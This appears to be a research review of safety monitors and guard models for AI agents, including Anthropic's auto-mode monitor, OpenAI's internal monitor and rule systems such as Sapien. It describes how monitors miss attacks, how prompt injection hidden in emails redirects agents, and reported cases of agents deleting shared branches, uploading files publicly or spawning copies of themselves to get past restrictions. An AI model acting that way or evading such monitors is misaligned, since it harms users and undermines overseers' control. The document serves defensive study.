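Training on the other four domains gave 94% of the improvement in detection but only 65% of the improvement in locating the error. A builder who only wants to stop the agent could therefore use the monitor in the new domain almost unchanged. Having the agent go back and retry is riskier, because if the monitor places the error too late, the agent restarts with the mistake still in its history.

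To pass the location test, the monitor must give the right step number and describe the error in words that overlap with the reference description. Liu and colleagues added the second requirement after finding that models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying the error. Planting most errors in the middle steps may have made the step numbers easier to guess.

The experiment tested the monitor in a new domain, but with the same three types of error, planted by the same procedure as in the other domains. A real agent in a new domain may make other kinds of errors. The monitor could also have learned to spot the planting itself. Every normal trajectory is an original, while a language model wrote the later part of many bad ones, so a change in writing style might reveal them in any domain. The 0.7-point gap in detection comes from a single held-out domain and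 is smaller than the 3.5 points of F1 that the monitor lost overall when the team increased its training set from 50,000 to 60,000 examples.

### The same case in another format

Suppose someone wants an assistant to leak customer records. The attempt may appear as a chat message, as a database query halfway through a trajectory, or as a note that one agent passes to another. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, compared guards on three tests that present such cases differently:

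- ATBench, from Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, contains 1,000 agent trajectories, of which 497 are unsafe. The guard has to decide whether anything unsafe happened.
- PolicyGuardBench pairs an agent's trajectory with a written rule. The guard has to decide whether the agent broke that rule.
- DynaBench, from Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, pairs a chatbot conversation with a set of written rules.

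The table gives F1 scores. AgentDoG is a guard trained on agent trajectories, which *AgentDoG* (2026) introduced.

| Guard | Main training material | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Requests and replies | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Trajectories with a rule | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Trajectories | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| DynaGuard-4B | Conversations with rules | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
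| UniGuard-0.6B | Each case in several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard's fall from 87.6 to 7.1 means it caught only about 4% of the unsafe trajectories in ATBench. Its own benchmark also consists of agent trajectories, so unfamiliarity with agents can't be the whole explanation. ATBench formats its logs differently and tests for safety in general instead of compliance with one stated rule, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the fall. A company that chose PolicyGuard for its high score and then used it without specific rules might find that it misses almost all unsafe behavior.

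UniGuard's training is meant to make the format irrelevant. Pham's team took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, kept the original requests and replies, and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, single-agent trajectories and multi-agent trajectories. One unsafe reply, for example, became a trajectory in which an agent picks a malicious tool and another in which a reviewing agent ignores a privacy warning. There were 8,482 examples in all.

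The guard learns to label each example and also turns it into a list of numbers. Training pulls together the lists for versions of the same case with the same label and pushes other cases away. The share of examples whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same case rose from 3% before training to 43% afterwards. Without this part of the training, the average F1 on the three tests fell by 20.5 points.

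UniGuard scored an average of 45 points higher on the three tests than its base model, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, and did almost as well on ordinary requests and replies. But on its own benchmark, PolicyGuard scored 23 points higher than UniGuard, so a company with a fixed format and clear rules would do better with the specialist. UniGuard's ATBench result is also weaker than it looks, because a guard that flagged all 1,000 trajectories would get the same F1 of 66.4, which is almost the same as GPT-5.2's.

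Pham and colleagues don't claim that UniGuard can handle new domains, tools or kinds of harm. Its training data already included agent trajectories, so ATBench tested it on a new format for recording them. Larger versions with four and eight billion parameters scored within about a point of the small one, which suggests that its small size didn't limit its score.

### Which verdicts a person should check

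A company can let a guard decide clear cases and send doubtful ones to a person, but this works only if the guard's confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error measures the gap between the two by grouping verdicts with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 25 and 5 points, so the calibration error is their average, 15 points.

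PolicyGuard's calibration error was 15 points on its own benchmark and 45 on ATBench. Since it was right about half the time on ATBench, its average confidence there was probably about 95%. If only low-confidence cases went to a reviewer, few of its mistakes on ATBench would have been reviewed.

UniGuard's training uses the different versions of each case to correct overconfidence. If c is the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version, and r is the average probability it gives to the correct label on the others, the penalty is

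0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If the guard is 95% confident about a chat message but assigns only 60% probability to the right label on the other versions, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. If the two percentages are reversed, the penalty is 0.009. The penalty for overconfidence is twice as large because an uncertain prediction can still trigger a request for help, while a confident mistake goes unchecked. UniGuard's calibration error was between 6 and 10 points on the three tests, compared with between 25 and 38 without this penalty.

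Pham's team then set a confidence threshold on their own data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself, leaving at most 200 of every 1,000 trajectories for review. On ATBench, the version trained without the penalty decided only 34%, leaving 659 for review. The version trained with the penalty decided 73%, leaving 267.

With the smaller queue, the automatic verdicts had a lower F1, 75.0 compared with 87.5 for the version that kept only its easiest cases. The experiment doesn't compare the two at the same number of reviews, so it shows that calibration makes the workload more predictable, not that it catches more harm for the same effort. Good calibration alone is also weak evidence that a guard is useful. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories, a guard that always answered "unsafe, 50% confident" would have a calibration error of zero.

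### Rules written after training

Many rules depend on the business. Hoover's team give the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Ordinary guards check for harms such as violence or hate speech, not for refund offers. DynaGuard therefore takes the company's rules as input along with the conversation, and checks whether the chatbot broke any of them. It can also explain the violation so that the chatbot can correct its reply.

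For training, the team wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 different rule sets. Language models wrote the conversations, and GPT-4o labelled them one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules most reliably. Three people checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with these labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

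The test set has 543 examples, and none of its rules appear in the training set. Its rule sets are longer, with a median of ten rules versus four in training. DynaGuard scored 75.5 on this test, which shows that a guard can apply rules it has never seen about as well as GPT-5.2 does. LlamaGuard3, a guard from Meta with fixed categories of harm, scored 13.1, even though the team had added "policy violations" to its categories and supplied the rules.

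Training on thousands of rule sets may explain only part of DynaGuard's score, because UniGuard scored within a point of DynaGuard with no written rules in its training data. DynaGuard's ability to apply new rules also didn't carry over to a new format. It scored 59.3 on PolicyGuardBench, where the rules apply to an agent's actions, while GPT-5.2 scored 81.8. Adding rules from PolicyGuardBench's training set to UniGuard's training data raised UniGuard's score by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench but by only 0.4 on DynaBench.

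Long rule sets can also cause more false alarms. Suppose a guard checks each rule separately and wrongly reports a violation on 2% of checks. If these errors are independent, it will flag 18% of acceptable conversations under ten rules and 84% under 91, the largest number in DynaBench's test set.

A guard could also do well on such tests by recognising behaviour that most companies forbid, without using the rules it is given. *AdaGuard* (2026) addresses this by training on cases where either the rules or the agent's actions change, so the guard has to connect each change to the rules the agent breaks. It also names every broken rule instead of giving a single verdict. All these guards still need someone to write the rules down.

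### Small specialists and large general models

Researchers disagree about whether a builder needs a specialised guard. Liu's team conclude from TrajAD that general models of any size can't locate errors. *AgentDoG*, published in January 2026, reports that general models clearly outperform existing guards at judging whole trajectories.

The two papers tested very different models. The general models in the TrajAD tests were Gemma 3, Phi-3 and two versions of Qwen3, none with more than eight billion parameters. They located the first bad step in 3% to 9% of cases, compared with 54% for TrajAD. This supports training a small model for the job but is little evidence of what a large one could do. The general models that did well in *AgentDoG* included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and most of the guard models they beat had been trained on chat messages. Small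 general models did poorly in *AgentDoG* too.

AgentDoG is a specialized model that competes with the large models. Its developers began with a taxonomy that classifies each hazard by its source, how the agent fails and the resulting harm. They sampled one category from each of these three dimensions and had language models simulate a matching trajectory, using a library of about 10,000 tools. This produced more than 100,000 trajectories, about half of which passed quality checks.

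The paper's main test was an earlier version of ATBench, with 500 trajectories and tools that didn't appear in AgentDoG's training. Li's team later released the version with 1,000 trajectories, which are more than twice as long. Some contain a danger that takes effect several turns after it is planted. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Monitor | F1, 500 cases | False alarms, 500 cases | F1, 1,000 cases | False alarms, 1,000 cases |
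|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | 93.0 | 10% | 71.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 18% | 71.8 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.1 | 1% | 74.9 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.9 | 30% | 25.5 | 4% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 12.7 | 0% | 7.3 | 1% |

AgentDoG's lead disappeared on the harder test, where it flagged most of the safe trajectories. AgentDoG and GPT-5.2 had the two highest scores on the earlier test, but both scores may be inflated. AgentDoG had trained on trajectories produced by the same process as those in the test, and GPT-5.2 was one of four models that helped label the test. In 273 of the 500 cases, all four models agreed and their answer became the label. People checked only a fifth of those labels.

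GPT-5.4 had the best F1 on the larger test, at 76.7. Small differences between these scores mean little, because the same model can score higher or lower when another team tests it. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports 69.8 for GPT-5.4 on ATBench.

Specialist monitors keep a clearer advantage at explaining what went wrong. On the larger ATBench, AgentDoG correctly identified the source of the danger in 47% of unsafe trajectories, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4. Both did badly at identifying how the agent failed, with AgentDoG correct in 17% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14%. Some of the failure categories are hard to tell apart, and human annotators agreed on them only 67% of the time.

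Part of this advantage probably comes from learning the categories. When Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3.5 model on 2,000 new trajectories from their own generator, its accuracy at naming the source rose from 7% to 32%, almost level with GPT-5.4. Its F1 also rose from 82.0 to 87.3 on R-Judge, a benchmark they describe as built from real agent records. So the model learned something about real danger from the synthetic examples, as well as the names of the categories.

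The evidence therefore supports using a large general model to decide whether a trajectory is unsafe, if the company can afford to run one, and a trained specialist model to sort incidents into fixed categories. It is still unclear whether a large model could also find the first bad step, because the TrajAD tests didn't include a large model.

### One step or the whole trajectory

Some guards, like DreamGuard, check each tool call before the agent makes it, because checking a finished trajectory is too late to stop a deletion. Zheng's team tested guards on three sets of whole trajectories and two sets of single steps. StepGuard is their own guard, and TS-Guard comes from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026).

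| Guard | Whole trajectories (F1) | Single steps (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| TS-Guard | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 83.3 |

AgentDoG was made by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on whole trajectories, which made the model worse at judging individual steps. Zheng and colleagues found that AgentDoG caught 99% of unsafe cases but also flagged nearly three-quarters of safe ones. This is probably because it learned to call a trajectory unsafe if anything in it was unsafe. For example, an agent might read an email with a hidden instruction to send money, ignore the instruction and open the user's calendar. Opening the calendar is safe, even though the trajectory contains a dangerous email.

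Mou and colleagues found the same problem in other models. On steps from AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter hidden instructions of this kind, GPT-4o caught every unsafe tool call but flagged 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and flagged about 7% of the safe ones. TS-Guard is trained to answer three separate questions about each step: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action follows from an attacker's instruction, and whether the action is safe.

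StepGuard learns the difference from groups of similar trajectories. In each group, one trajectory contains an unsafe action at a chosen step. Two others are identical up to that step, but then the agent refuses in one and finds a safe way to continue in the other. A fourth uses the same tools for a harmless task. The guard therefore can't succeed by reacting to a suspicious opening or the name of a powerful tool. Adding the harmless trajectories raised its F1 on one step test from 69.2 to 75.2.

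The team also tested StepGuard on sources of danger it hadn't been trained on. An early version trained on only two of ATBench's eight sources, malicious requests and hidden instructions, scored 78.1 on the other six. A version trained on all eight scored 80.7 on those six, and the untrained model scored 35.6. As with TrajAD, the new cases were generated by a similar process, so this is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has put in a taxonomy.

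A guard that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, so StepGuard's training tracks its accuracy on safe and unsafe actions and gives more weight to whichever is lower. With this training, a guarded agent completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks, up from 85.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning, while successful attacks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The trade-off between safety and usefulness was worse on AgentHarm, which tests agents with harmful requests. StepGuard cut the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

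The response to an alarm can matter as much as the guard. Mou's team tested two responses to alarms from TS-Guard, using a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. Without a guard, attacks succeeded 56% of the time and the agent completed 27% of its users' tasks. When an alarm ended the task, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and the agent completed 21% of tasks. When the agent instead received the guard's analysis and could choose another action, the attack success rate was also 1%, but the agent completed 43% of tasks.

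### Reading a guard's internal features

A guard's answer may leave out information that its network has already computed. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson tested this in September 2026 with pairs of trajectories that had identical messages and an identical final tool call. In the unsafe version, the called tool's description lacked information needed to justify the call. Three guards did no better than chance at rating the unsafe version as more dangerous.

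The difference was still present inside the networks. Jiao and Anderson subtracted the average internal features of the safe trajectories from those of the unsafe ones, then measured how far each new trajectory lay in the resulting direction. This picked out the unsafe version in up to 94% of pairs. Making the same edit to a tool the agent never called left the result near chance, so the signal wasn't just a reaction to a shorter description. Openly harmful content followed an almost unrelated direction, which suggests a guard trained to recognise harmful messages won't necessarily recognise misuse of tools.

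They used this finding to build a monitor called TACIT. It passes the trajectory through an ordinary language model and uses a small classifier to turn that model's internal features into a score. Like SAFE, it depends on the features of one network, but that network is part of the monitor, so an update to the agent doesn't change what the features mean.

A monitor can score much higher on benchmarks it was trained on than on unfamiliar ones, as TACIT did. After training on part of each of six benchmarks, TACIT's best version averaged 86.2 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases), compared with 62.3 for AgentDoG, the best rival guard. When Jiao and Anderson left one benchmark out of training at a time and tested on that one, TACIT averaged 65.7 and AgentDoG 61.1. On ATBench, TACIT's score fell from 94.5 to 58.7, slightly below AgentDoG's.

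TACIT's speed advantage doesn't depend on the benchmark. It took 40 milliseconds per trajectory because it generates no text. AgentDoG, which writes a very short label, took 53 milliseconds, and a Qwen3Guard model of the same size took 215 to write about 13 tokens. Checking every step of a 100-step run would add about 4, 5 and 21 seconds, respectively. Mou and colleagues consider two earlier agent monitors, ShieldAgent and AGrail, too slow for such checks because they reason and verify at length, but accept some delay from their own guard's written feedback.

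A bare score can't provide that feedback. In another of Mou's tests, attacks on a guarded agent succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only a safety rating and 7% when it also received the guard's analysis. A builder could score every step with a fast guard and run a slower one for an explanation only when the score is high, but the slower guard would not check the dangerous steps that the fast one misses.

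## Checking an agent's actions against what the user authorised

Most guard models check for unsafe behaviour or breaches of a written rule. Some coding agents now run under a monitor that instead checks for unauthorised actions, even useful ones. This approach suits a generalist policy because the monitor needs no record of normal runs. It can compare an action with the user's request even when nobody has given the agent that task before.

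*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) divides authorisation into four questions to settle at every step: who gave the command, whether the overall task is allowed, whether the action serves that task, and whether information stays where it belongs. An action can pass all four and still go further than the user wanted. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, a branch is a separate line of work, stored either on the programmer's own computer (local) or on a server that colleagues share (remote). The agent finds the remote branches that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. This serves the task, but the programmer may have meant only the local branches.

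### What the monitor reads

The branch example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapted it from the company's log of incidents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user to approve each command or file change, though users can turn the approvals off. In auto mode, launched in March 2026, a language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether to approve an action before it runs.

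Most actions never reach that model. Claude Code lets the agent read files and search text without a check. The agent can also make unchecked edits inside the project folder, where version control makes changes easy to review. The model checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. This saves time but leaves part of the definition unenforced, since an agent can read more files than the request calls for without being checked. The model runs a check only if the agent then tries something riskier, such as sending the contents somewhere.

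In the branch example, the monitor receives the user's request and the agent's two commands, one to list the branches and one to delete them. It doesn't receive the list or anything the agent wrote about its plan. Anthropic removes the agent's words because they could mislead the monitor, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had implicitly approved the deletion. It removes the results of commands because they can include files and web pages in which attackers have hidden instructions. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

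Anthropic also tried giving the monitor other inputs and tested it on a set of actions that went beyond the user's permission. The monitor missed more of them when it also read the agent's messages and the results. It missed the fewest when it read only the commands, but it then also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen input doesn't let the monitor trace where a detail came from. In another logged incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Without the search results, a monitor can't determine whether the agent found that job or made it up. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the user never named the target, which might belong to someone else.

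Delegation can also hide the fact that the user didn't authorise an action. When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a deletion the user never requested looks like a direct order. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

### From a request to a block

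The monitor works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again with a different final instruction and reasons in writing before deciding. Harmless actions usually pass the first stage, so most of them skip the slower reasoning.

Every user's monitor has the same fixed instructions on how to interpret commands and permissions. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor has to judge what the script does. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Users can fill three slots in the middle of these instructions:

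- The trusted surroundings, such as a company's own storage and code repositories. By default, the monitor trusts only the repository in use.
- The kinds of action to block. The default list has more than twenty, including irreversible deletion and switching off logs.
- The exceptions, such as sending changes to the branch that the agent is working on.

For the remote branches, the second stage would go roughly as follows. Deleting them is destructive and hard to undo, so it matches a rule, and no exception covers it. The user's request to "clean up old branches" is too vague to authorise deleting a batch of shared branches, so the monitor would block the command.

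The agent gets the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. It might delete the local branches only, or ask what the user meant. If the user answers "the remote ones too", the monitor can read that message when the agent tries again. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

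By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the monitor is designed never to approve, even with the user's consent. These include sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take such an action has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

### The launch tests

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

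| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real oversteps | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also approved some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, which raised the miss rate on real oversteps by about ten percentage points.

If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would give an agent that made 100 calls a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic can accept this because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false block. If each false block ended the session, long jobs would often fail.

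The miss rate is much less certain. The monitor missed 17% of the 52 oversteps, or about nine, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. If the true rate were 30%, a test of this size would still produce nine or fewer misses about 3% of the time. If it were 9%, the test would produce nine or more about 4% of the time.

Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to catch. The people giving the instructions also worked at an AI company, and other users may phrase their requests differently.

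### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. One user, for example, had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the existing history on the server. Tidying a pull request can involve a force-push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases, the monitor treated a single earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

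Better detection of dangerous commands would do little to fix this, because the monitor had already identified a force-push as dangerous. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would presumably catch more oversteps, but it would also block actions that users thought they had already approved.

The error is a problem for the whole approach. Without a list of forbidden actions like those Zhang and colleagues wrote, auto mode has to infer the limits from a sentence or two, and the agent has usually inferred its permission from the same words.

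### Paid testers and planted commands

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's monitor with people. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran.

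The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People who approve commands out of habit add almost nothing as a second check. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have meant asking a person about every command.

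Whether they are the right comparison depends on what a user would otherwise do. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's requests, which suggests that many approve by habit, although most of those requests are probably harmless and should be approved. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off, and in those sessions the alternative to auto mode is no check.

But the testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own work is at risk, because they were working in an environment built for the study, where a bad command would have had no consequences for them. In its March article, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in its August article it still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

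People also look more closely at questions that merit their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. It might therefore be fairer to compare auto mode with a person who approves a plan and then sees only the few actions that depart from it, but the study didn't test this.

The planted commands were probably easier for auto mode to catch than real oversteps. Researchers had inserted them into sessions where nobody had asked for anything similar, so the user's messages contained less that the monitor could mistake for consent. The study also reports no false alarm rate for either side.

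Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. This supports auto mode only weakly, because users chose their own mode and the sample contains only flagged sessions. Auto mode would look safer if its sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons. For example, ten harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 160 flagged sessions but only 2.5% of 400.

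### Attacks on the monitor

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, the miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic never received, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

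This is the only Anthropic result that compares an earlier and a later version on the same attacks. The overall miss rates of 17% in March, 11% with the planted commands and 7% here don't show that the monitor improved, because the tests contained different actions and an unchanged monitor might have produced all three rates.

Trajectory Labs ran a second outside test, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The same kinds of attack succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The test is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, though, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, with only 0.09% succeeding without auto mode.

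### Checking after the fact

OpenAI has taken a different approach with the coding agents its staff use, describing in March 2026 a monitor that reviews their trajectories after the event. The monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and sends more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI reported finding agents that tried to upload files to the public internet and agents that called other copies of themselves to get past restrictions. These agents were generally too eager to finish the user's task.

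The two companies thus give their monitors nearly opposite material. An agent's reasoning can reveal why it took a step that looks innocent, but it can also contain the sort of excuse that Anthropic wanted to keep from its monitor, so auto mode never reads it. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, since checking actions can catch an agent that takes a forbidden action while hiding its purpose, and reading the reasoning can catch one that writes down a bad purpose but does nothing forbidden.

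The timing of the check matters at least as much. A review within half an hour would find the deleted branches, and a colleague with a copy might restore them, but nobody could recall a file that had already gone to the public internet. However, a monitor that runs afterwards has time to read the whole trajectory, and its false alarms don't interrupt anyone's work.

OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. Its miss rate is still unknown, because nobody knows what both the employees and the monitor overlooked. The monitor uses one of OpenAI's strongest models to check agents built on similar models, so they may make the same errors, a problem that also affects robot policies and their judges. OpenAI says it runs several monitors on each trajectory, some of them older models.

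A monitor also can't catch oversteps in work it never receives. OpenAI put its coverage in March at 99.9% of internal coding traffic. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at a broader category, all internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR estimated only about 75% to 94% of this traffic was eligible for monitoring. Both figures may be right, because they cover different traffic at different times. At METR's coverage rates, a monitor that caught 90% of the oversteps it received would catch between 68% and 85% of all oversteps, assuming they were spread evenly across the traffic.

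METR also had doubts about Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's own risk assessment had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

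The outside reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their doubts also aren't a measurement of auto mode, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several safeguards for internal use and treats monitoring after the fact separately from classifiers that block an action. Still, the reviewers had read more than the public and came away less confident in the monitoring, which is a reason for caution about figures that a company selects and publishes itself.

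### Rules written for each request

Auto mode interprets the user's permission each time the agent acts. A system can instead interpret it once, before the agent starts, and turn it into rules that ordinary code enforces. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an early version of such a system built at Google. A language model reads the request, descriptions of the tools and facts that the developer trusts, such as the user's name and contacts. It then writes a rule for each tool, with a reason that a person can check.

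In one example, Alice asks an agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The rules allow it to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid deleting email. The rules are fixed before the agent reads messages from strangers, so an instruction hidden in a message can't loosen them.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 without rules and 12.0 with Conseca's rules, partly because the rules sometimes forbade harmless steps that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it. The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, it could forward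 them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

These rules can't depend on anything the agent discovers while working. If a user writes "refund the person who sent me money last week", the right recipient and amount are in the transaction history, which the rule-writing model hasn't read. A rule that allows payments without specifying either would let a hijacked agent send any sum to anyone.

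Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, address this with rules that cover a sequence of actions. For the refund, the agent must first read the transactions, and may then pay only a person and an amount that appear in last week's transactions. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the first rule allows the agent only to open the list. The system writes further rules once it has the list's contents, on the grounds that the user has let whoever wrote the list decide what the agent should do.

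Sapien's security test assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. An attack counts as blocked only if no sequence of permitted actions could achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo's short tasks, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a plain list of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, Sapien blocked 65% of 212 attacks and the list blocked 32%. The Toolathlon attacks misuse tools that the task requires. In one, the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the summary to present a rejected candidate as a strong hire. A list of permitted tools can't prevent this because the agent needs the same tools to write an accurate summary.

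Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the rules in place. They finished between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without it. On 20 of the Toolathlon tasks, each run with four models, agents finished 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

Sapien and auto mode treat vague requests in opposite ways. Sapien turns a vague request into broad rules, which may permit harmful actions, as Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", Sapien might well write a rule that allows the agent to delete remote ones. Auto mode is meant to block that deletion because the request is vague. Tiffany and colleagues leave such cases to a separate step that asks the user to confirm risky actions, which would bring back some of the approval requests that people tend to accept without reading.

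Developers can also write the rules in advance. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) organises them by users' likely purposes, with a default for requests that fit none. This avoids relying on a model to write new rules for each request, but a more general agent will have to use the default more often.

### The model and the local facts

Auto mode looks like a strong example of a general monitor. It uses a single language model with fixed instructions for any programming task, so nobody has to collect runs or retrain it for a new project. Its knowledge of what commands do and how people phrase requests comes from the language model.

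Some of its decisions, however, depend on facts that no model could infer from the command. The same command to send code to a repository can be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. The command `git reset --hard` discards changes that the user hasn't saved to the project's history, so it does no harm if there are none. Anthropic now gives the monitor the repository's visibility and the state of the user's files before it judges such commands.

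These additions seem to have helped a good deal. Anthropic attributes the improvement after Apollo's attacks mainly to extra context about the agent's environment, including new rules for handling data, rather than to a better model. Because the context included both general rules and local information about the repository's status, it is hard to separate how much each contributed to the fall from 12% to 7%.

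Sapien's results give a rough idea of how much the choice of model matters. When Tiffany and colleagues had four models write the rules, the share of AgentDojo attacks blocked varied by only two percentage points. Moving from a list of tools to rules about sequences and arguments raised the share by about ten points. On 40 of the Toolathlon attacks, the share blocked varied more, from 63% to 85% depending on the model. A better model may therefore help most on long tasks, where there is more to anticipate.

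Missing local facts also caused some of Sapien's failures on legitimate work. One request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel", and the rule required that exact name, but the database called it "London Luxury". The rule-writing model had interpreted the request correctly but had no access to the database, because it is kept away from outside data to protect it from hidden instructions. Auto mode makes a similar tradeoff by withholding the results of commands from its monitor. Software can look up the facts that Anthropic has since added without showing the monitor untrusted text.

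A monitor needs different information for each new kind of work. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but it had published safety figures only for Claude Code. Repository status doesn't help with an email, where the monitor might instead need information about whether a recipient works for the company or whether the user has written to that person before. An organisation can supply some of this information once, in the slot for trusted surroundings, and the monitor's accuracy will depend partly on how well someone has filled in that slot.

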